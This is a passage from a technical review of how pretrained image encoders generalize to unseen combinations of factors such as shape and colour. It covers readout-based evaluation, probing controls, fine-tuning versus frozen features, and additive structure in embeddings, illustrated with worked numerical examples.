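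Accuracy on FunnySprites, which has 14 abstract shapes, depends a lot on the readout. The table gives the percentage accuracy on held-out combinations, first with a linear readout and then with one that has two hidden layers. Chance is about 7%.

| Network | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
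| ViT-L, DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| ViT-L, CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |
| ResNet-50 from scratch | – | – | – | 80.1 |

The from-scratch score comes from the same paper's architecture comparison, which rounds the coverage down to 92%. Both coverage figures mean 13 of 14 combinations per value.

With a linear readout, only DINOv2 clearly beat training from scratch. The DINO ResNet-50 tied, and the other ResNet-50 and CLIP did slightly worse. With hidden layers in the readout, all four encoders did better than training from scratch, by 2 to 15 points. On this dataset, the claim that every pretrained encoder beats a network trained from scratch holds only with non-linear readouts, which can use information in the embedding that a linear readout misses.

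CLIP's linear readout gained just one point when coverage rose from 75% to 93%. If missing combinations were its main problem, covering more of them should have helped more. It seems more likely that CLIP's embedding doesn't record the differences among these odd shapes, or their orientation, clearly enough, since captions rarely describe either. Measuring decodability would help settle this, but Uselis and colleagues report it only for the networks they trained from scratch.

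Performance also varied by factor, which the averages don't show. In a separate test that assumes additive structure, CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on shape, scale and orientation. On MPI3D, all the encoders identified colour almost perfectly but did worse on shape. Colour was also one of the easy factors for networks trained from scratch, so pretraining could improve performance more on shape.

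### Two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet

The two ResNet-50s in the table allow the cleanest comparison of training methods, because they share an architecture and both learned from ImageNet photographs, one with labels and the other, DINO, without. With linear readouts, DINO led by only 1 to 4 points, but with hidden layers it led by 10 to 15 points at every level of coverage. A likely reason is that training on category labels does little to preserve fine details of shape and orientation. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and DINO's training also differs from ordinary supervised training in other ways, such as how it crops and alters the images.

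In a second such pair, from the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, a supervised ResNet-50 with a linear readout lost an average of 21 points in unusual settings, slightly less than the 24 lost by the SimCLR version. When only half of the classes varied, the two had almost the same gap, at 45.4 and 45.1 points. The task was to name the object's class, which is close to what a model learns from ImageNet labels, whereas FunnySprites requires a model to report details that those labels leave out. Self-supervision therefore seems to help with some factors rather than with composition in general.

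### Animals on new backgrounds

Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, report much larger gains from pretraining. They used PUG images that each show two animals on a background. The images cover 32 kinds of animal, 10 backgrounds and 5 textures. A vision transformer embeds the patches of each image, and a second module summarizes the embeddings in three vectors called slots, ideally one for each animal and one for the background. A linear readout then predicts both animals and the background from the slots.

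The researchers built three tests, each with a different kind of held-out pair. They first trained the whole system from scratch. Two versions learned from labels, one with a transformer as the second module and one with Slot Attention, in which the slots compete for patches. A third version learned without labels by reconstructing the images. All of them scored 99.8% or more on seen combinations. Their accuracies on held-out combinations were as follows:

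| Held-out pairs | Share of images in training | Labels, Slot Attention | Labels, transformer | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 26% | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 63% | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Animal and animal | 50% | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

An image counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so the scores are lower than an average over factors would be. A model that got each label right 84% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 60%. The networks with near-zero scores on backgrounds may still have recognized some factors. A network that named both animals correctly but always got the background wrong would score zero here, but 67% on the average used by Uselis and colleagues. The networks trained with labels did make at least one mistake on almost every image. Random guessing would get all three labels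 right once in several thousand images, and the test set has 32,000, so these networks did no better than chance.

The texture test is easier in one respect, because the readout only has to recognize a blue elephant as an elephant, without naming the texture. The training set is also more than twice as large as in the background test. New pairs of animals caused hardly any trouble, probably because the animals never overlap in these images and a network can recognize each one from its own region.

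Brady and colleagues then replaced the first transformer with a pretrained one. Two encoders pretrained on ImageNet alone, DINO and I-JEPA, improved accuracy on new backgrounds. (I-JEPA is a self-supervised method that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image.) Encoders pretrained at larger scale, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, improved it further. Supervision during pretraining also helped. The pattern was similar but weaker for textures, as one would expect given that networks trained from scratch already got more than half of the images right.

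The content of the images may explain why these results differ from the modest gains on FunnySprites. Animals in natural scenes are common in photographs and captions, so pretraining is much more likely to teach an encoder to distinguish an animal from its surroundings than to distinguish one abstract outline from another. The pretraining images may also have included some of the held-out pairs of animal and background, which is less likely for shapes that the researchers invented.

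### What else differs between the encoders

The ranking of encoders in these studies doesn't show which part of pretraining helps. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that their encoders differ in architecture, objective and data. They suggest that larger-scale pretraining gives a network starting weights from which training reaches only solutions that also work on new combinations. They say that testing this would require keeping the architecture and objective fixed while gradually adding pretraining data.

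In a similar earlier study, Ibrahim and colleagues took four kinds of model and compared a version pretrained on the standard ImageNet with one pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The larger dataset reduced the average performance drop in unusual settings for three of the four, both with linear readouts and with fine-tuning. In the experiment where only half of the classes varied, however, the average gap was almost the same with the smaller dataset (50.6 points) as with the larger one (50.7). More images may therefore help a model tolerate new factor values but not stop it from learning a shortcut between a factor and a class. Fine-tuning on such a lopsided training set is a severe test, though, and ImageNet-21k's 14 million images are far fewer than the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP.

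On FunnySprites, DINOv2 led CLIP by about 10 points at 93% coverage. Both used the same size and type of transformer, so the gap must come from differences in their data or objectives. DINOv2 also beat the ResNet-50 trained from scratch. A transformer architecture alone doesn't explain that lead, because the transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch did worse than the ResNet-50 on this dataset. Those transformers were much smaller than a ViT-L, however, so size could still play a part.

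Uselis and colleagues used the held-out combinations to choose both the best point in training and the best readout for each encoder. The network trained from scratch always had linear heads, so choosing the readout gave the pretrained encoders an extra advantage. This choice can make a large difference, such as 12 points on the DINO ResNet-50 at 93% coverage.

In another respect, the comparison favours the network trained from scratch, because all of its weights can adapt to the benchmark, whereas a frozen encoder's features were learned for other purposes and cannot change.

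The combined results across datasets also don't reliably rank encoders by accuracy. Because some datasets are harder than others, Uselis and colleagues divided each encoder's scores by its own maximum before averaging. At 25% coverage on FunnySprites, DINOv2 scored 70% and CLIP 64% with the non-linear readout. If their scores at 93% coverage (95% and 84%) are their maxima, the adjusted scores are 74% for DINOv2 and 76% for CLIP, which puts the less accurate encoder ahead. The adjusted scores are useful for measuring how much an encoder depends on coverage, but they don't measure its accuracy.

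### Freezing or fine-tuning

Labelled images can't introduce a new shortcut into a frozen encoder's embeddings, although the readout can still learn one. Fine-tuning lets the network pick up details that pretraining left out, but also lets the whole network learn any shortcut in the labelled images. The older studies disagree about which effect is stronger.

Schott and colleagues trained only the last layer of their ImageNet networks and consistently got worse results than with full fine-tuning. Since their task includes exact positions, the frozen features may have lacked the necessary information.

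Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning generally makes models less robust, because it increased the average accuracy drop in unusual settings from 19.8 to 20.4 points. But fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 72% to 83% in the standard setting and from about 52.5% to 62.3% in the unusual settings. The increase in the average drop is also due to a single model, MAE, whose accuracy was too low to fall much before fine-tuning. Its drop grew from 7 to 30 points. Without MAE, fine-tuning reduces the average drop from 21.0 to 19.4 points. Their data therefore support fine-tuning more than their conclusion suggests, at least for new factor values.

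In *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2024) compared the options on real images. Their benchmark, CG-Bench, pairs classes with domains, such as photographs and sketches in Office-Home and DomainNet, camera locations in iWildCam, and regions in FMoW's satellite images. Some pairs are missing from training, and the model has to name the class. The table gives the accuracy of base-sized transformers on the held-out pairs, in per cent (for FMoW, accuracy in the worst region).

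| Encoder and method | Office-Home | DomainNet | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text prompts | 50.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| CLIP, frozen with linear readout | 41.0 | 4.7 | 14.4 | 27.6 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 51.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 38.7 |
| CLIP, Compositional Feature Alignment | 54.3 | 7.3 | 18.3 | 41.6 |
| DINOv2, frozen with linear readout | 40.0 | 4.8 | 19.6 | 25.5 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 38.6 | 5.3 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
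| DINOv2, Compositional Feature Alignment | 39.2 | 5.6 | 22.8 | 38.5 |

The very low scores on DomainNet mostly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the held-out pairs. They ran CLIP with text prompts on every pair and held out the 20% of pairs with the lowest accuracy. CLIP therefore scored 61.7% on the seen pairs and 6.6% on the held-out ones before any training on the benchmark. On Office-Home, it started at 89.2% on seen pairs and 50.3% on held-out ones. So most of the gap after training can't be due to leaving those pairs out of training. The comparison between methods is more informative, since every method is tested on the same hard images.

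For CLIP, fine-tuning beat a linear readout on all four datasets. For DINOv2, fine-tuning was far better on FMoW and slightly better on DomainNet, but worse on the other two. On iWildCam, DINOv2 did better when the researchers fitted a linear readout before fine-tuning the whole network, reaching 23.1%. Fitting the readout first is meant to prevent the large changes to the pretrained features that a randomly initialized readout would cause.

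On Office-Home, CLIP's linear readout also scored 9 points lower than plain text prompts on held-out pairs, though slightly higher on seen ones. Uselis and colleagues used fitted readouts for CLIP. These are a reasonable choice for unusual factors such as abstract shapes, but for ordinary objects, text prompts can generalize to new combinations better than weights fitted on a limited set of combinations.

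Wang and colleagues designed Compositional Feature Alignment to get the benefits of fine-tuning without the shortcuts. With the encoder frozen, they first fit two linear readouts, W₁ for the class and W₂ for the domain, and keep them at right angles (W₁W₂ᵀ = 0). They then freeze the readouts and train the encoder. For an image with embedding z, class y and domain e, the loss is

(1/K) · CE(β₁W₁z, y) + λ(1/E) · CE(β₂W₂z, e),

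where CE is the cross-entropy, K and E are the numbers of classes and domains, β₁ and β₂ are scales, and λ sets the weight of the domain term. In a simplified model that treats each embedding as freely adjustable, they prove that the minimum has the form z = W₁ᵀa + W₂ᵀb, where a depends only on the class and b only on the domain. Each training embedding is then a sum of a class part and a domain part. They note that even perfect alignment on the training images doesn't guarantee the same form for held-out pairs.

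In their experiments, however, Wang and colleagues set λ to zero when training the encoder, to save computation. This removes the domain term from the loss, so the proof no longer explains the results. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method gained 2 to 3 points for CLIP on three datasets and lost 0.2 on DomainNet. For DINOv2, it gained less than a point on three datasets and 8.4 on iWildCam, where fitting an ordinary readout before fine-tuning did as well. Averaging the encoder's weights from before and after training gained another 2.6 points for CLIP on Office-Home but lost 5 points on FMoW.

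## What a linear readout shows and does not show

Most scores for pretrained encoders come from readouts. A readout's score depends on the encoder, the part of the network that supplies the embeddings, the kind of classifier, and the images used to fit it. Two papers can therefore both report that an embedding "encodes shape" after measuring different things.

### Three measurements

Researchers use linear readouts in three ways. They fit a readout on all combinations to measure decodability, or on only some to measure transfer. With CLIP and SigLIP, they can also make a readout from text prompts without any fitting.

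| Measurement | What a high score shows | What a low score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Some linear boundary separates the factor's values across all combinations | No such boundary exists, or the readout had too few examples to find it |
| Transfer | The boundary found from these combinations also works on the held-out ones | The boundary found doesn't carry over, although a better one may exist |
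| Text prompts | The vectors for these words separate these images | The image embedding, the text embedding or the wording is at fault |

A low transfer score is hard to interpret without a decodability score, because the embedding may not distinguish the values clearly in any combination.

With text prompts, only the pretraining data determine whether a combination is new to the model.

CLIP's text prompts can be more or less accurate than a fitted readout. On the Office-Home images, the prompts beat a fitted readout by 9 points on held-out pairs. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports the opposite for scenes with several objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. When CLIP matches such images to captions, it behaves as if each caption were an unordered list of words, so it confuses which colour belongs to which object. Yet linear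 readouts fitted on its embeddings recovered each object's attribute with an accuracy of 0.96. The image embeddings therefore contain the pairing, and the errors come from how CLIP compares them with text.

### A four-point example

Suppose an encoder's embedding has just two numbers, x and y, and all images of a combination have the same embedding:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
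| Circle | (1, 0) | (0.4, 1) |

If a researcher fits a readout for shape on all four points, the line x = 0.2 separates the squares from the circles. For colour, the line y = 0.5 separates the two colours. Both factors are 100% decodable.

Now the researcher holds out the blue circle. Any vertical line between x = 0 and x = 1 separates the two squares from the remaining circle, so the training data don't determine a single line. Standard training favours the line with the widest margin, the one farthest from the nearest point on either side. Uselis and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this widest-margin solution when the data are linearly separable.

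Here the widest-margin line for shape is x = 0.5. The blue circle, at x = 0.4, falls on the squares' side, so the readout misclassifies its shape. The widest-margin line for colour is still y = 0.5, which correctly puts the blue circle among the blue points. The colour readout therefore transfers to the blue circle but the shape readout doesn't, even though both attributes are perfectly decodable.

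The line x = 0.3 would have fitted the three training points and also classified the blue circle correctly. The failure therefore comes from the encoder and the fitting method together. The readout's direction is useful, because the blue circle has a higher x than either square, and only the threshold is wrong. A score based on ranking, such as the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random circle gets a higher score than a random square), would be perfect here.

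The result also depends on which combination is missing. With widest-margin lines, shape transfers if the held-out point is red and fails if it is blue. Without the blue square, for example, the line for shape becomes x + 0.6y = 0.5, and the blue square scores 0.6, which puts it on the circles' side of the line. Colour transfers in all four cases, and shape would too if the blue circle were at (1, 1), where additive structure would put it.

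### Cross-condition generalization in neuroscience

Neuroscientists measure transfer in much the same way. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys doing a task with eight trial conditions. They fitted a linear decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. They averaged its accuracy over the possible choices of training and test conditions, and called the result cross-condition generalization performance.

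In the four-point example, one can fit a readout for shape on the two red points and test it on the two blue ones, then do the reverse. The first readout gets one of two right and the second gets both right, so the average accuracy is 75% for shape, compared with 100% for colour. Averaging avoids relying on one lucky or unlucky choice of held-out combination.

Bernardi and colleagues also explain how a variable can be perfectly decodable even though its decoder does not transfer to new conditions at all. Suppose each of four conditions is a random point in three-dimensional space, with the average activity of three neurons as its coordinates. A plane can separate any two of the points from the other two, so a linear decoder can recover every variable, including meaningless ones. But a decoder fitted on two of the conditions performs at chance on the other two, because the positions of the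 points are unrelated.

The researchers measured this flexibility with shattering dimensionality, which is a decoder's accuracy averaged over all 35 ways of splitting the eight trial types into two equal groups. It is highest for random points, where transfer is at chance. It is lower for four points at the corners of a square, which allow perfect transfer, because no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. A moderately distorted square can score well on both measures, as did the three brain regions they studied. Transfer therefore doesn't require a perfectly regular arrangement, although a large enough distortion makes it fail, as in the four-point example.

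*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a later theory for predicting transfer directly from geometry. The theory combines four geometric properties in one formula, which accurately predicted generalization in artificial networks and in recordings from rats and monkeys.

### Low scores and missing information

A linear readout can fail even when the embedding contains the information. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear readout on each layer of a network. Readouts on later layers usually did better, even though a layer can't contain more information about the label than the layer before it, because the network computes it from that layer.

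"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" compares a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody could recognize the lion from it quickly enough to react.

Passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of a small, untrained convolutional network reduced a linear readout's test error from 8% to 2%. Random layers can't add information about the digit, so the readout's extra errors on the original images must have come from the form of the information.

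A low linear score can thus mean that the information is missing, that it is encoded non-linearly (as some of it evidently is on FunnySprites), or that the readout had too few examples. The case for missing information is stronger when flexible readouts trained on plenty of data also fail. Information is certain to be missing only if images with different factor values have the same embedding, as with a square in dSprites before and after a 90-degree turn.

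### High scores and separate factors

A high decodability score doesn't show that the encoder represents a factor separately. A ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, but ten digits in ten colours make only 100 combinations. If the average embeddings of those combinations are linearly independent and individual images stay close to them, a linear readout can assign any label to any combination. It could label a red 3, a green 3 and a blue 3 as "3" by fitting each combination separately, even if their embeddings share no common direction for "3".

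Uselis and colleagues measured decodability of about 100% in networks trained from scratch on a moderate share of the combinations. This result doesn't show that the embeddings distinguish the digits in the same way in every colour.

If factors are correlated, a high score may not show that the embedding contains the target factor. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested readouts on a representation that lacked the target feature but contained another one. When the two features were uncorrelated, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level for two values. Accuracy rose with the correlation because the readout used the other feature.

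In photographs, a readout for "camel" can likewise score well by detecting sand. Measuring decodability on a balanced set with every combination of colour and shape avoids this problem, because colour then does not predict shape.

### Readouts with hidden layers

A non-linear readout can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also memorize combinations more easily. In the four-point example, suppose the task is to separate red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations. No straight line can do this, because the segment joining those two points crosses the segment joining the other two. A readout with a hidden layer can learn this task, and it can learn shape in the same way, by treating the four combinations as separate cases.

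Uselis and colleagues restrict their 2026 analysis to linear readouts because, with a powerful enough readout, any encoder that gives each combination a different embedding would appear compositional.

This objection is much stronger for decodability than for transfer, because memorizing the training combinations doesn't give a readout the answers for held-out ones. If adding hidden layers to the readout raises accuracy on held-out combinations, as it mostly did on FunnySprites, the embedding must contain information that helps with new combinations. The gain doesn't show that the encoder arranges the factors simply, since the hidden layers may have partly rearranged them. A linear readout is therefore the better test of the encoder's arrangement, while a non-linear readout is the better test of what a user could get out of the encoder.

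### What an average can hide

An average over several factors can hide a failure on one of them, especially if it covers many. Uselis and colleagues (2026) report the mean over six factors on dSprites: shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour.

Suppose one encoder scores 98% on five of these factors and 10% on orientation. Its average is 83%, the same as that of a second encoder that scores 83% on every factor. If the second encoder's errors are independent across factors, it gets all six right on about a third of images, whereas the first can do so on at most 10%. The first encoder is useless to someone who needs orientation, but it is the better choice for someone who needs only colour and shape.

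In the four-point example, the average on the held-out blue circle is 50%, the same as the expected score from coin tosses. Reporting each factor's score next to its own chance level avoids both problems. The number of images with every factor correct is also useful, but it doesn't show which factor failed.

### Control tasks

Researchers can test how much a readout can memorize by training it on arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained readouts on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A readout can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. They call the difference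 in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

| Readout | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Compared with the linear readout, the readout with a large hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its high part-of-speech score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear readout's nearly identical score. The linear readout also memorized a good deal, so linearity doesn't fully prevent memorization. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, didn't reliably widen the gap between real-task and control-task accuracy.

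For image factors, one could give each combination a random label, so that a red 3 might count as "7" and a blue 3 as "1". A readout fitted on all combinations would then have to identify each combination and memorize its label. If it did almost as well as on the real digits, high decodability would be weak evidence that the encoder represents digits separately from color. This control can't be used to test transfer, because the random label of a held-out combination is unpredictable.

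*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks of this kind are unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task is a pure memorizer. Selectivity therefore measures how much easier the real task is than memorization, but it can't show how the readout solved the real task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limitations of readouts in language research.

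Newer controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits readouts on the internal states of language models as they write out their reasoning. A state's position in the reasoning gives a clue to its label, so a readout could rely on position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main readouts did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

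The second control suits a study of shape where colour is the suspected shortcut. The researcher shuffles the shape labels among images of the same colour and fits a new readout. Colour predicts the shuffled labels as well as it predicts the real ones, so if the readout is more accurate on the real labels, something other than colour must explain the difference.

### Untrained encoders and the choice of readout

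Determining how much pretraining contributes to a readout's accuracy also requires testing a readout on the same architecture before training. Even random layers have helped a readout classify handwritten digits, and colour should be especially easy to recover from an untrained network. Uselis and colleagues included a randomly initialized vision transformer in their 2026 comparison, and it was consistently among the worst performers. It had the same architecture and size as one of their pretrained encoders, so architecture and size alone can't explain the difference between the two.

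The way researchers choose among readouts also affects the reported accuracy. If ten readouts are equally good and each test score has an independent random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 3 points too high on average. Uselis and colleagues (2025) chose by test accuracy. This can also select a readout that does transfer better, but a user without labels for the held-out combinations couldn't have identified it.

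One remedy is to choose using images of the training combinations, as Camposampiero and colleagues did. Another is to split the held-out combinations into two groups, one for choosing and one for the final score. The second method makes the final score fair, but it still requires labels for some new combinations.

### Layers, pooling and patches

Most studies fit readouts on a network's last layer before its classifier, but an earlier layer sometimes works better. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze networks and compared readouts from this layer and earlier ones on data that differed from the training data, for example in how digit and colour were correlated. With readouts fitted on the original training data, using an earlier layer improved accuracy by 7 points on Colored-MNIST and by 20 points on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

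A possible reason earlier layers can give better readouts than the last layer is that training pulls the last layer's embeddings towards a single point for each class, which removes other details. The advantage depends on the architecture. When Uselis and Oh fitted readouts on plenty of data from the new distribution, an earlier layer gained 16.8 points over the last layer for a ResNet on Colored-MNIST, but only 1.1 for a vision transformer.

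These experiments changed correlations, image noise or style and didn't hold out whole combinations, so the gains may differ for composition. Uselis and Oh also used labelled images from the new distribution to choose the layer, so a researcher who has only the training combinations wouldn't know which layer to use. Still, a failure on the last layer doesn't show that the whole network lacks the information.

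Pooling can remove information too. The final feature map of a ResNet-50 is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each location, or 100,352 in total. Averaging over the grid produces an embedding of only 2,048 numbers. This discards most information about where an object was, unless the numbers themselves encode its position. That may be one reason the frozen ImageNet networks of Schott and colleagues did badly at predicting exact positions. Vision transformers raise the same issue, since a readout can use either one vector for the whole image or the embeddings of separate patches.

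Keeping every location in a ResNet-50 would give a linear readout 49 times as many weights as averaging over locations, which makes memorization easier. Alain and Bengio recommend reducing the number of features for this reason, and they averaged over locations in their own ResNet-50 experiment. The averaging complicates their comparison of layers. Error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, but if they also averaged the input image, the readout there received only three numbers, the mean levels of red, green and blue.

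### Same or different

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) show how much the results of a linear readout and fine-tuning can differ for CLIP. They trained models to decide whether two objects in an image were identical, using squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They trained on one kind of object and tested on new objects of all four kinds. The results raise the same problem of interpretation as a test of held-out combinations, although the study isn't such a test, because the label describes a relation between two objects and the test objects are themselves new.

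The table gives the percentage accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer, first after fine-tuning the whole network and then with a linear readout on the frozen embedding. Chance is 50%.

| Training objects | New objects of the same kind | Average over the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 / 81.9 | 97.8 / 53.2 |
| Characters | 99.4 / 94.4 | 82.0 / 53.9 |
| Textured shapes | 100 / 99.9 | 68.5 / 63.5 |
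| Photographs | 100 / 100 | 72.6 / 56.9 |

After training on squiggles, the readout was barely better than chance on other kinds of object, while the fine-tuned network was almost perfect. (The fine-tuned scores are medians of five runs, and one of the five runs on squiggles did much worse on other objects.)

The readout's failure shows that a boundary fitted on CLIP's final embeddings of squiggles doesn't carry over to other objects. It doesn't show that CLIP's pretraining was useless for the task, since it gave fine-tuning a much better starting point than training from scratch or pretraining on ImageNet labels. The same architecture trained from scratch on squiggles scored 51.7% even on new squiggles. A version pretrained on ImageNet labels and then fine-tuned reached 95.4% on squiggles but only 58 to 66% on the other three kinds of object.

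The success of fine-tuning also does not show that the frozen network could already compare objects in a general way. Fine-tuning on 6,400 labelled images changed all the network's weights and may have built the comparison from simpler features. Alternatively, the frozen network may compare objects in earlier layers but lose the result before the final embedding. Tartaglini and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lepori and colleagues, who found that vision transformers compare whole objects in early layers. Fitting readouts to CLIP's earlier layers before any fine-tuning would help separate these explanations.

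Some of the low scores may also come from a misplaced threshold, as in the four-point example. The network fine-tuned on textured shapes got only 55.4% of the handwritten characters right, yet its area under the ROC curve was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. It usually gave identical pairs higher scores than different ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new images. Tartaglini and colleagues report only accuracies for the linear readouts, so the same problem could explain part of the readouts' failure.

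## Additive structure in image embeddings

In the four-point example, the readout for shape misclassified the held-out blue circle, whose embedding was (0.4, 1). Going from the red square at (0, 0) to the red circle at (1, 0) adds (1, 0). If going from the blue square at (0, 1) to the blue circle added the same vector, the blue circle would be at (1, 1), and the readout would have classified it correctly. An encoder has additive structure if changing a factor from one given value to another always adds the same vector to the embedding, whatever the other factors are.

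Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define the property for any number of factors. For colour and shape, it means that there is one vector u for each colour and one vector v for each shape such that

z(red square) = u(red) + v(square),

and likewise for every other combination. The published paper calls such embeddings "linearly factored", while another version of *Linear Spaces of Meanings* calls them "decomposable".

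Additive structure strongly restricts the embeddings. Four colours and four shapes make 16 combinations, and 16 unrelated vectors can span 16 dimensions. Trager and colleagues prove that additive embeddings of m factors with n values each span at most 1 + m(n − 1) dimensions, which is 7 in this example.

The factor vectors are not unique. One can add any vector to all the colour vectors and subtract it from all the shape vectors, and every sum stays the same. The vector for "red" therefore has no meaning on its own, although the difference between "red" and "blue" does. Trager and colleagues make the vectors unique by centring them. They write each embedding as z = z₀ + u + v, where z₀ is the average over all combinations and each factor's vectors sum to zero.

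### Factor vectors by averaging

If images of every combination are available, the centred vectors can be computed by averaging alone. The vector for "red" is the average embedding of all red combinations minus the average embedding of all combinations. Both averages include every shape equally often, so the shape vectors cancel, leaving the difference between red and the average colour.

Real embeddings are never exactly additive. Trager and colleagues show that the same averages then give the additive approximation with the smallest total squared error.

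The main tests of additive structure used CLIP's text embeddings. The photographs in MIT-States are labelled with 115 adjectives and 245 objects, which form 28,175 possible pairs. With a separate caption embedding for each pair, CLIP identified the right pair for 7.7% of the images. When each caption embedding was replaced by the sum of one adjective vector and one object vector, drawn from a set of 360, accuracy rose to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, the same change lowered accuracy from 12.4% to 10.8%. The approximation was worse for phrases with a special meaning, such as "black friday". The average squared error was 0.225 for "black" and "green" combined with "friday" and "day", but 0.053 for the same colours combined with "car" and "bike".

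Trager and colleagues also tried a text encoder with random weights. Its error on MIT-States was 0.04, compared with 0.23 for the trained encoder, and they conclude that embeddings are already compositional before training. But the untrained encoder's embeddings are also much closer together, with an average squared distance of 0.10 between two of them, compared with 0.78 after training. As a share of this distance, the error falls from about 40% before training to 29% after it, and on the shoes from 71% to 28%, so the trained encoder is more additive relative to the spread of its embeddings.

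Some additive structure is expected even without training, because "red car" and "red house" share a word. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which have no word in common, additive structure appeared only in the trained encoder. Images of red things similarly share pixel values, so an untrained image encoder may also be partly additive.

*Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) recovered factor vectors for several encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, by averaging the embeddings of photographs. It used these vectors to recognize attribute-object pairs missing from the labelled images, such as a sliced banana when those images showed sliced bread and whole bananas. This also worked for DINOv2, which was pretrained without captions, so an encoder doesn't need captions to develop some additive structure. The evidence was stronger on datasets with more varied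 content.

Users normally scale CLIP's embeddings to length one. Exact sums can all have the same length only if the difference between any two colour vectors is at right angles to the difference between any two shape vectors. To avoid this restriction, Vaish and colleagues map the embeddings from the sphere to a flat space that touches it at their mean, and take the averages there.

### Two combinations per value

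A researcher who wants to predict missing combinations cannot average over all of them. Uselis and colleagues (2025) prove that seeing each value in only two combinations is enough to predict the rest if the embeddings are exactly additive and the factor vectors are linearly independent in a sense explained below.

An example with three colours, three shapes and embeddings of a single number shows how the recovery works. The training set is their cyclic grid with k = 2:

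| | Square | Circle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −3 | −1 | ? |
| Blue | ? | 0 | 2 |
| Green | −1 | ? | 3 |

Simple averages give the wrong answer here because each colour appears with a different pair of shapes, so the shape vectors no longer cancel. The average is −2 for red, 1 for blue and 1 for green, which makes blue and green look identical.

Instead, one writes an equation for each of the six seen combinations, such as u(red) + v(square) = −3, and solves them together. The six seen numbers average zero, so z₀ = 0. The centred solution is −1, 0 and 1 for red, blue and green, and −2, 0 and 2 for square, circle and star. Adding the colour and shape values gives the missing entries, which are −1 + 2 = 1 for the red star, 0 − 2 = −2 for the blue square and 1 + 0 = 1 for the green circle.

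The same predictions follow from the differences between seen combinations. Going from the blue circle to the blue star adds 2, so going from the red circle to the red star must also add 2, which gives −1 + 2 = 1 for the red star.

### Checking the proof

The proof by Uselis and colleagues has three parts. They first show that the average over the training combinations equals the average over the whole grid. This is correct for the cyclic grid because every value appears equally often, so the centred vectors cancel.

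In the second part, they set up 2n equations for the 2n unknown vectors and wrongly state that the equations are independent, so that there is exactly one solution. In the example, adding the equations for the red square, blue circle and green star gives the sum of all six unknowns, and so does adding the equations for the red circle, blue star and green square. For any n, therefore, only 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

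The missing equation corresponds to the ambiguity described earlier, in which a vector can be subtracted from every colour vector and added to every shape vector. Requiring each factor's vectors to sum to zero removes it. The ambiguity also doesn't affect any predicted embedding, because the vector cancels in every sum, so the result still holds. Uselis and colleagues (2026) give the correct count in their later paper, proving that the equations for m factors have rank at most 1 + m(n − 1), or 2n − 1 for two factors. They also prove that the centred vectors are unique.

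The error probably had no effect on their experiments. A solver that requires an invertible matrix would fail on these equations, but a standard least-squares solver returns the solution with the smallest vectors, which here is the centred one.

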